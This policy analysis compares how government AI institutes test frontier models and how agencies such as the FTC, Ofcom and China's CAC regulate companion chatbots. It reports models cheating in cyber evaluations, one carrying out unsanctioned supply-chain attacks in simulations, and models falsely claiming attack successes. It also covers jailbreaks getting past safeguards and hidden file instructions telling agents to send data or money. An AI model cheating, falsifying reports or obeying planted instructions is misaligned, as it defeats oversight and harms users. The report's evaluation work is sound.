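US AISI and UK AISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published a month later, covers all but safeguards.

Each institute ran its own tests. In some, the model answered questions, and another model usually graded the answers and a person checked them. In others, the model worked as an agent in a simulated computer environment until it finished a task or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the models at work, and specialists looked for jailbreaks in Sonnet.

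The institutes compared each model with similar ones that were already available.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet 3.5 | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
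| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 0% means the agent improved nothing and 100% means it matched the best improvement people had made. The other rows show the share of tasks solved.

The institutes concluded that o1 was largely on par with the comparison models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. In the cyber tests, o1 did worse than at least one comparison model on the British test but beat them all on the American one, where its lead of ten percentage points amounted to only four challenges.

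The scores also seem to depend on more than the model. In November, the upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving another AI model. In December, it was one of the models compared with o1, but the best of those models scored only 49%. The American institute had probably changed its set-up, or else the score varies that much between runs.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their set-up to help it recover from errors but warned that a better-optimised version might perform better. A test before release can therefore underestimate what the released product can do.

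Sonnet scored about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice biology research questions, and mostly well below human experts. It did better with access to bioinformatics software, and sometimes beat the experts. These results come only from the American tests, because the British institute withheld its biology findings for both models.

Publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's safeguards in most of the American institute's test cases, and the British institute, which also used private jailbreaks, could routinely get past them. The institutes added that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective and differs between developers and between the two countries. They were open about their methods, and their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the instructions for the model that graded answers in the American safeguard tests.

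One institute belonged to a commerce ministry and the other to a science ministry, but they tested the same domains. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a body's ministry explains its priorities, because the two institutes had agreed to work together. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped the American institute with its cyber tests of o1, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

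### Tests in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's publications list contains no later joint report on an American model. Evidence of newer tests is scattered across the institute's posts and the system cards in which developers describe their models' abilities and risks.

The table uses the institutes' posts and, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). "Results" means an institute has published findings. "Named" means Anthropic lists the domain among those tested by outside groups, including government organisations. A dash means these sources show no test of that model, though an unpublished one may exist.

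| Domain | Sonnet 3.5, Nov 2024 | o1, Dec 2024 | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Results | Results | – | Results | Results | – |
| Biology and chemistry | Results (US, biology) | Results (US, biology) | – | Named | – | – |
| Software and AI research | Results | Results | – | – | – | – |
| Safeguards | Results | – | – | – | – | – |
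| Misalignment | – | – | Results | Named | – | Results |
| Persuasion | – | – | – | Named | – | – |
| Consumer harm | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Pre-release tests cover cyber risks more often than any other. Only the later tests cover misalignment and persuasion, and none covers consumer harm or content control. CAISI did test Chinese models for political narratives, but those models were already public.

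The table probably understates work on safeguards, because AISI has published that work separately. Its publications include a September 2025 post on its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a February 2026 post on an automated method for finding jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

The cyber results are the most detailed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a simulated 32-step network attack that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and later set Kimi K3 a similar test. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

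Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office computers it had to get through first. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A government test of one version can evidently go out of date within weeks, even when the product keeps its name.

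These simulations are easier than many real attacks because no defenders try to stop the intruder and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI has also run cyber tests on much of the GPT-5 family. Its charts compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, but don't show whether AISI tested those four models before OpenAI released them. It is also unclear whether AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release.

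The only mention of persuasion comes from Anthropic, which lists cyber, loss of control, CBRN and harmful manipulation. These are the four compulsory risks in the EU Code of Practice, and Anthropic, as a signatory, may have organised its outside testing to fit them. The list may therefore reflect European rules more than what any government institute chose to examine.

### How misalignment testing entered the set

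Of the institutes' 2024 tests, those in the software and AI development domain came closest to testing for misalignment. They measured how much a model can do by itself. AISI took a similar approach in April 2025 with RepliBench, its set of self-replication tasks. Both sets of tests measure ability, so a model could get full marks on RepliBench and never try to copy itself in real use.

To test a model's tendencies, researchers instead give it an ordinary task, leave a harmful option open and see whether the model chooses it. In November 2025 AISI published alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. By April 2026 it was also testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This matters because AI companies use models for this research, and a model that tampered with it could hide its own faults.

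These tests came late, but AISI was already interested in the subject in August 2024, when it announced projects on how a developer could argue that a future system was safe, with a focus on loss of control. Researchers also learn little from testing whether an agent misbehaves during a long task until agents can do long tasks. Progress in AI therefore seems to explain the timing better than a change in AISI's priorities.

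Cyber testing also produced evidence about misalignment. On 21 July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. After agents attacked real targets that month, AISI tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, for the same conduct. It reported in September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

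CAISI has published nothing comparable on an American model. The British institute therefore introduced misalignment to the published tests, and it was still part of the science ministry when it did so.

### The American framework of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a formal but voluntary process for testing models before release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the process. They had to consult NIST, among others, but the order does not name CAISI.

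The process has three stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

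Cyber capability determines which models the order covers. The agencies must maintain a classified process for measuring this capability and use it to set the threshold. The order does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or loss of control, so it may not cover a model that is excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

The order covers fewer risks than CAISI's existing tests, which also include biosecurity and chemical weapons, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. The finished framework may be somewhat broader. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define either term, so the risks could include biology. The framework excludes open-weight models.

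The order fits poorly with the idea that ministries' missions explain which risks a government prioritises. The NSA and CISA deal with cyberattacks, so their priorities match their missions. But the White House set the subject and chose the agencies in the same document, and according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the process began with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. Officials seem to have become worried about a particular danger and then given the work to agencies that already handled it.

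The timing of the tests also suits misuse better than misalignment. Criminals cannot use a model until they have access to it, so a test shortly before release can come early enough. A misaligned model could do damage before release, inside the company that built it. Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely from 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, and announced the model on 7 April. A test 30 days before the announcement would have come 12 days after this internal use began.

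The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government had decided to show the final text only to participating companies. According to leaked details, government reviewers must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final product.

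The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The administration agreed that month to a narrower request but then declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

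The government's list of what it withheld is informative by itself. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Withheld record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| A draft executive order, which the government cites on the framework's legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

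Officials were therefore clearing partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework. The first of these messages is dated one day before OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The two events are probably connected, but the list does not include the model's name.

The public still doesn't know which companies take part, which models are covered, what the cyber threshold is or what the tests found. The reason for the secrecy is also a little unclear. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. But in October the government gave national security as one reason for withholding the framework too.

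The process is also unlikely to be voluntary in practice. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI's limited launch came two weeks later. The Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration on much else, argues that companies that have seen this happen will not feel free to refuse. That seems right, although OpenAI got approval for a general release in July.

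### What published tests reveal about priorities

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. At least five reports had been published by then: two joint reports from 2024 on American models and three later ones on Chinese models. Even if a few more are public, outsiders are judging the centre's priorities from a small part of its work.

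Unpublished results are concentrated in particular risk areas, so counting published findings can give a misleading picture of what governments prioritise. In 2024, AISI published no biology findings from either joint test, although its staff tested biology both times. The same could now happen with cyber in the US. The president's order uses cyber capability to determine which models need attention, but it also classifies the measurements. Cyber could therefore come to look neglected in American publications, even though it is the danger that most worries the White House.

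Which models a government tests before release also depends on developers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials reportedly feared that American companies more widely were becoming protectionist. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

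At about the time of the refusal, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so refusals may not become common. If they did, AISI would publish fewer tests of new American models even though its priorities had not changed. Access may also favour tests of some risks over others. The first EU body reported to be testing Mythos 5 was the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which began in September after months of talks. Its results are likely to be about cyberattacks, even if the AI Office in Brussels is more worried about other risks.

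Some risks are also much easier than others to test in a few weeks. In many cyber challenges the model has to find a hidden piece of text, so a computer can tell whether it succeeded. A persuasion study on the scale of AISI's is hardly practical for a secret model due out next month, and emotional dependence may take months to develop.

This explains only part of the gap on consumer harm, because some tests for it are quick. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview covered suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety and political bias, even though the company was giving the model to only a few partners. A government institute could run similar tests. AISI studies related questions, such as how the wording of a question affects chatbots' flattery and whether they admit to being AI when asked, but it has published this work as general research rather than as checks on a new model.

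The absence of published tests for biological risks is therefore weak evidence of the institutes' priorities, since they have good reasons to keep those results secret. But publishing how a new chatbot responds to a suicidal user would not help anyone build a weapon, and developers already test for this. The lack of any government results on this kind of consumer harm is thus fairly good evidence that the institutes do not consider it their responsibility.

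## Which agencies act on consumer harm from chatbots

Other agencies have taken on at least part of that responsibility. Companion chatbots are an example of how governments divide the work. These chatbots play a character, such as a friend or romantic partner, and may talk with the same person every day for months. Some users, including children, become emotionally dependent on them.

### The FTC's orders and what followed

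The main US agency is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and is an independent commission rather than part of a ministry. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

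The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm before and after release, how they approve characters, what they do with personal information from conversations, and how they make money from users' engagement. The last question, which has no equivalent in CAISI's evaluations, matters here because a company that earns more when people keep talking has a reason not to discourage dependence.

The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years to produce a report, according to Claims Journal (2025), although the FTC can use what it learns to open investigations. The agency does not seem to have published a report on this one yet. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of its business or assets (Minnesota Attorney General's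 Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. On 15 October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents about those incidents. Eleven days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Nothing public connects this investigation to the chatbot study, and Anthropic was not one of the seven companies in that study.

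If the incidents include the summer's attacks by AI agents on outside systems, the FTC is investigating misalignment as consumer harm. This would fit its powers, which concern unfair and deceptive treatment of consumers. It has no separate power over AI systems that escape human control.

The FTC has also moved closer to regulating content. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy stating that developers "likely" deceive consumers if they steer a model's answers towards aims that users do not expect. Developers could avoid liability by clearly disclosing those aims. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion piece, objects that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumers and treats editorial choices as false advertising.

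The proposal's remedy is disclosure, so by that measure it belongs under consumer harm. But to enforce it, officials would have to decide whether a developer had put another aim above accuracy, perhaps in answers about politics. The US therefore separates consumer protection from control of content less clearly than the FTC's study of children suggests.

State governments have taken much of the remaining action. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes them as filling a "policy vacuum left by Congress". State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026 (Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). California's law lets people sue AI companion companies without waiting for a regulator to act (Mills, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, 2026). Companion platforms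 have settled five wrongful-death cases.

Florida's attorney general has gone further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Such guardrails resemble the outside checks that frontier institutes carry out, but here a state official is seeking them in a lawsuit about young people and violence.

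### Britain and Italy

In November 2024, Ofcom explained in an open letter to online services how the UK's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The Act covers a service if its users can share a chatbot's output with each other or build characters for other people to talk to. It also covers chatbots that search several websites or can generate pornography.

Character.AI, whose users create characters for each other, would therefore fall under the Act, but a companion chatbot that talks privately with one user and does none of these things would not. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with a chatbot that encourages suicide, but not with one that makes someone dependent on it without producing anything illegal.

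AISI has surveyed how many people use AI for emotional support, but it cannot order a company to change its product. Ofcom has legal powers, but they depend on a chatbot's functions and the content it produces, not on how attached its users become.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation, partly for inadequate age checks. Mills considers age checks the most immediate test of compliance for companion companies.

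To act against Replika, the authority needed to show only that the company had handled personal data unlawfully, which is much easier than proving that a chatbot caused someone's loneliness or distress. The drawback is that a companion app could have a sound legal basis for using personal data and excellent age checks and still make adults dependent on it.

The EU AI Office has not acted on dependence on chatbots, because dependence usually falls outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The Italian case shows that European regulators have acted on companion chatbots, though someone who read only the Code of Practice could conclude that they had not.

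### China's measures on human-like interaction

China has national rules written for these products. The CAC issued them on 10 April 2026 with the state planning commission, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they do not involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules in English.

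The duties follow a user from registration onwards:

- **Registration.** The provider must ask for the user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact where necessary.
- **Ordinary use.** The provider must make clear that the user is talking to an AI, and remind the user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. It must not use the conversation to stop someone from leaving.
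- **Dependence.** If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must display a prominent reminder, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. It may not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a goal of the service.
- **Crisis.** If a user is extremely upset, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows an intention to commit suicide, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

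Latham & Watkins describe the two-hour reminder as applying to users who already show signs of dependence. Article 18 of the measures puts it in a separate sentence that covers continuous use by anyone, so the duty seems broader.

Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode, in which guardians can receive safety alerts, block characters and limit spending.

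Providers must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch a service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the provider handles crises, users' ages and how long they use the service. App stores must check that providers have completed the assessment.

The maximum fine, for violations that have harmed someone's life or health, is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), well under a hundredth of the Italian fine. The power to suspend a service is probably a stronger threat to a large company.

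The CAC leads this work. It wrote the December 2025 draft, and Article 4 puts it in charge of coordinating the other agencies. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the closest Chinese counterpart to the FTC, is one of the five issuers. Digital Policy Alert also describes the system as centred on the internet regulator.

Article 8's list of prohibited activities starts with content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (roughly, accounts of history that the Party rejects) or violates socialist core values. It later bans flattering users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A company that offers a virtual grandson to a lonely pensioner must therefore keep the grandson's training data consistent with socialist core values and watch the pensioner for dependence, and it answers to the same regulator for both.

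Political content comes first in the list, but most of the detailed duties concern users' wellbeing, age and personal data. The measures are therefore better evidence than the unfinished standard on AI agents that binding Chinese rules now extend beyond content. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that China's earlier AI rules offered only limited guidance on human-like services. But the measures cite existing regulations on protecting minors online, so the subject was not entirely new to the CAC. They also use safety assessments, filing and labels, which the CAC already used for other AI services.

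### What an institute's silence shows

| Place | Agency | Main action on companion chatbots | Position of the frontier AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | FTC and state attorneys general | Study of seven companies; state lawsuits | CAISI has published no tests for emotional dependence |
| UK | Ofcom | Explained which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers | AISI studies emotional reliance but has no legal powers |
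| Italy | Data protection authority | €5 million fine for Replika's maker | The EU AI Office focuses on systemic risks |
| China | CAC, with four other agencies | Binding national measures | The CAC also guides TC260's AI framework |

Much of the apparent difference between China and the US in concern about consumer harm comes from how each government divides its work. China looks far more concerned when only the frontier AI bodies are compared, but including the FTC and the states reduces the difference considerably. Some difference remains because China has binding national rules on companion chatbots, while Congress has left most of the subject to the states.

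Just as CAISI can leave companion chatbots to the FTC, the CAC might leave weapons to the police or the military. In that case, the lack of weapons questions in the CAC's content standard would be weaker evidence of the state's priorities.

But this argument could excuse any omission, so it should count only if one can name the other agency and show that it has the power to act on that harm and a record of doing so. The FTC meets this condition, although its study has not yet produced visible results. Ofcom meets it only for some chatbots. The public record does not clearly identify such an agency for Chinese controls on weapons knowledge in AI models.

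Dividing work among agencies can also leave gaps even when every agency does its job. In Britain, for example, the Act missed private companion chatbots, and the government proposed extending the law to chatbots it had not covered. Even excellent AISI research on those products would not have given Ofcom any power over them.

The American system is slow to protect chatbot users. The FTC sent questions to Character Technologies in September 2025, and the company was bankrupt about a year later, apparently before the FTC had reported on the answers. The state attorneys general then had to seek protection for its users, including for children's safety and privacy, in a bankruptcy case.

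Expertise is also divided. AISI and CAISI can test a model themselves, while the FTC, in its study, asks companies to describe their own tests. An agency that relies on those descriptions may miss a harm the company never looked for. The institutes could test companion chatbots for the FTC or Ofcom, much as security agencies already help the institutes with cyber tests.

Even with one regulator in charge, Chinese providers also assess their own services, and provincial officials mainly review the paperwork, although they can carry out inspections. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), published in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, criticises the measures for unclear definitions and too simple a standard for deciding who is vulnerable. It calls for regulators to take users' mental state into account. The strictest protections depend on age, so the rules forbid a virtual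 partner for a healthy 17-year-old but allow one for a 30-year-old with severe depression.

Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, sees the opposite danger in the US, where dozens of overlapping state laws could burden companies without protecting children. Gaps and overlaps can exist together, since several states may regulate the same app's age checks while no agency tests how it responds to a suicidal adult.

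## AI institutes in France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada

Four government bodies are too few to show whether ministries shape priorities, because one unusual case can create or hide a pattern. France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada also have AI institutes, under quite different parent organisations.

| Country | Parent | Emphasis the parent's mission predicts |
|---|---|---|
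| France | The prime minister's defence and national security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate | Misuse and foreign interference |
| Japan | Economy ministry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | Standards and help for companies that adopt AI |
| Singapore | Digital ministry, through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Reliable digital products and protection of their users |
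| South Korea | Science ministry, through the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Testing methods and open scientific questions |
| Canada | Industry ministry | Commercial adoption |

The French arrangement was still in place in December 2026. The other four placements date from the institutes' founding in 2024, so they are a less certain guide to who directs those institutes now. The mandates of those four are to study AI risks and develop tests for them, which is broad enough to cover almost any later work.

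### France's security parent

France inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes it as a group of researchers and engineers from four existing bodies: ANSSI (the national cybersecurity agency), Inria (a computer science institute), LNE (a measurement laboratory) and PEReN (a team of experts on digital regulation). The security secretariat and the enterprise directorate steer the institute. ANSSI also answers to the secretary general, according to its annual report (ANSSI, 2026), which gives the secretariat a second link to the institute's work.

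The founding mandate looks like a compromise between the two parent bodies. LNE (2025) lists three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. Only the second is clearly a security task.

The work that INESIA presented on 7 December 2026 leans much further towards security. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), the institute published its first work that day. It has four strands:

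| Strand | What INESIA measures | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Whether a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system | Misuse |
| AI agents | Described in the same words as cybersecurity | Unclear |
| CBRN and explosives | What sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry models share | Misuse |
| Information manipulation | Where models stand on narratives in public debate | Mostly misuse |

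The repeated description of the agent strand is probably a copying error. This matters because a study of agents could be about either misuse or misalignment.

INESIA's information strand resembles CAISI's test of Chinese models for Communist Party narratives. INESIA's results are meant to help officials detect and describe foreign information manipulation, particularly when it uses AI, so the strand counts as work on misuse by foreign actors and not on content control.

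ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on cyberattacks. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes tests on flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system) and on a replica of a road tunnel, where AI models took control of the ventilation fans. The models also reported successes that had not happened. Nobody asks a model to report false results, so these cyber tests also produced some evidence about misalignment, as AISI's tests did in Britain.

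France fits the ministerial explanation better than any of the other four countries. At least two of its institute's four strands of work concern misuse, and a third mostly does. None is devoted to consumer harm, and ANSSI writes that all the work serves to adapt the state's response to national-security risks. ANSSI's summary lacks emphasis on reliability, perhaps partly because a cybersecurity agency would naturally describe the institute's work in security terms. Reliability is also funded separately, through a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems that Inria launched in September 2026, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026).

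European law could explain the French agenda almost as well. INESIA's strands nearly match the four compulsory risks in the EU Code of Practice, except that INESIA studies agents rather than loss of control. ANSSI says the work supports implementation of the AI Act. An institute under the economy ministry alone might therefore have chosen much the same subjects, though it would probably have done less on foreign interference. That strand is the most distinctive evidence of the security secretariat's influence, because the secretariat also oversees Viginum, the French service that detects foreign interference online.

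### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The other four institutes are linked mainly by their work in an international network. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it replaced "safety" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". It held its first joint test in San Francisco in November 2024. The participants in both the second and third tests were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The US took part in neither, although LNE had listed it as a member.

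Singapore led the second test, which examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

The institutes took 699 English prompts from public datasets and translated them, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts on its open-source testing toolkit, Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company. A third model graded each answer, and human annotators graded it again. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

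| Category | Prompts | Share | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | 36% | Misuse |
| Privacy | 148 | 21% | Consumer harm |
| Violent crime | 100 | 14% | Misuse |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | 14% | Misuse |
| Intellectual property | 100 | 14% | None of the four |

Misuse therefore accounts for about 65% of the prompts, even though a digital ministry's institute led the exercise. The share is a rough guide to priorities, because the prompts came from existing datasets and some were harmless questions included for comparison.

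Safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but for both models every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks and strongest at protecting intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes began with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions. A grader that looked only for a warning would miss this, and Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the automated grades.

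These results are only indicative, because most languages had a single run and few annotators. Some translations also kept details such as English names, which made the prompts less natural. The report does not show which model got which scores.

Testing across languages is the most distinctive part of Singapore's work, but it is weak evidence of a digital ministry's influence. Singapore has four official languages, so a science or health ministry would have much the same reason to check whether a chatbot is safe in Malay. The languages tested also depended on which ones the participating institutes' staff spoke. The test included Telugu and Farsi but not Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages.

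### Testing agents for leaks, fraud and cyberattacks

The third test was of AI agents, and the network published the results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Singapore led the strand on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and that the UK led the strand on cybersecurity. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a third leader of the exercise but does not assign it a strand.

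For its strand, Singapore used 79 tasks on leaks and 79 on fraud, in English and eight other languages. Two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, acted as agents with simulated tools. Two more models graded them, and people checked the grades. The tasks came in three forms:

- **A malicious request.** The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes by refusing.
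- **A hidden instruction.** The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent reads tells it to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores or refuses that instruction and still does the user's task.
- **A careless request.** The user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, for example, and one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

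Refusing a harmless task counts as a failure, much as China's content standard limits refusals.

The first two forms test for misuse, but the third is harder to classify. An agent that posts a password has done something its user did not want, so it meets this report's definition of misalignment, and the leak may also harm a consumer. But the most likely cause is that the agent did not recognise the password as secret, which is a much more ordinary fault than pursuing its own aim.

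Seah and colleagues treat the models' scores as secondary to the institutes' main aim, which was to learn how to test agents. The British strand included extra analysis of how prompt wording and bugs in the test machines affected results. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which subjects the institutes thought worth developing tests for than of how dangerous agents were.

The division of work fits what each lead country does at home. The UK took cyberattacks, which come first in AISI's agenda. Singapore took leaks and fraud, partly because companies were starting to use agents as personal assistants and in customer service, where the agents handle people's private information. A ministry that promotes digital business would naturally be concerned about this, so Singapore's choice supports the ministerial explanation better than the language tests do. Still, Singapore may have left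 cyberattacks to the UK simply because AISI had more experience with them.

Singapore's next project had a similar focus. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes how the Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart tested whether agents could do routine office work without leaking data. They used 12 tasks, including employee onboarding and web navigation, in a more realistic setting than the joint exercise. The test covered five kinds of leakage risk, such as agents failing to recognise a password as sensitive or to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. It did not cover weapons or political answers. The institutes presented leaks as a risk to organisations that use agents, so the work is at least as much about business confidence as about consumers.

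### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore also brings scientists together to agree on what AI safety research should cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the second version of the resulting document, followed a conference in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies, universities, the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, and the EU AI Office. IMDA provided part of the secretariat. Three of the IMDA staff who worked on the document are also listed as contributors to both joint tests, which shows how closely the agency and Singapore's institute work together.

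The main report groups research into four chapters: assessing risks, developing safe systems, controlling them in use, and making society more resilient. Resilience has its own chapter for the first time because misuse and malfunctions increased despite efforts to prevent them.

A summary for policymakers rearranges the research into seven areas. Four mainly concern misuse: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, sexual abuse imagery, and open-weight models. A fifth, agents in the economy, mixes misuse with unreliability. Another covers mental health and consumer protection, and here the summary recommends gradual trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, much like clinical trials of a drug. Consumer harm is more prominent here than in CAISI's reports or the EU Code's compulsory list. None of the areas is content control, although many contributors work in China. Governments differ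 so much on content control that a document recording points of agreement would tend to leave it out.

Loss of control is the last of the seven. Its section in the main report is a little over one page long, and another section of about two pages covers controlling highly capable systems. Together, the two sections make up roughly 9% of the 34 pages in the four chapters. Counting the whole chapter on control raises the share to about 15%, but some of that chapter covers ordinary monitoring.

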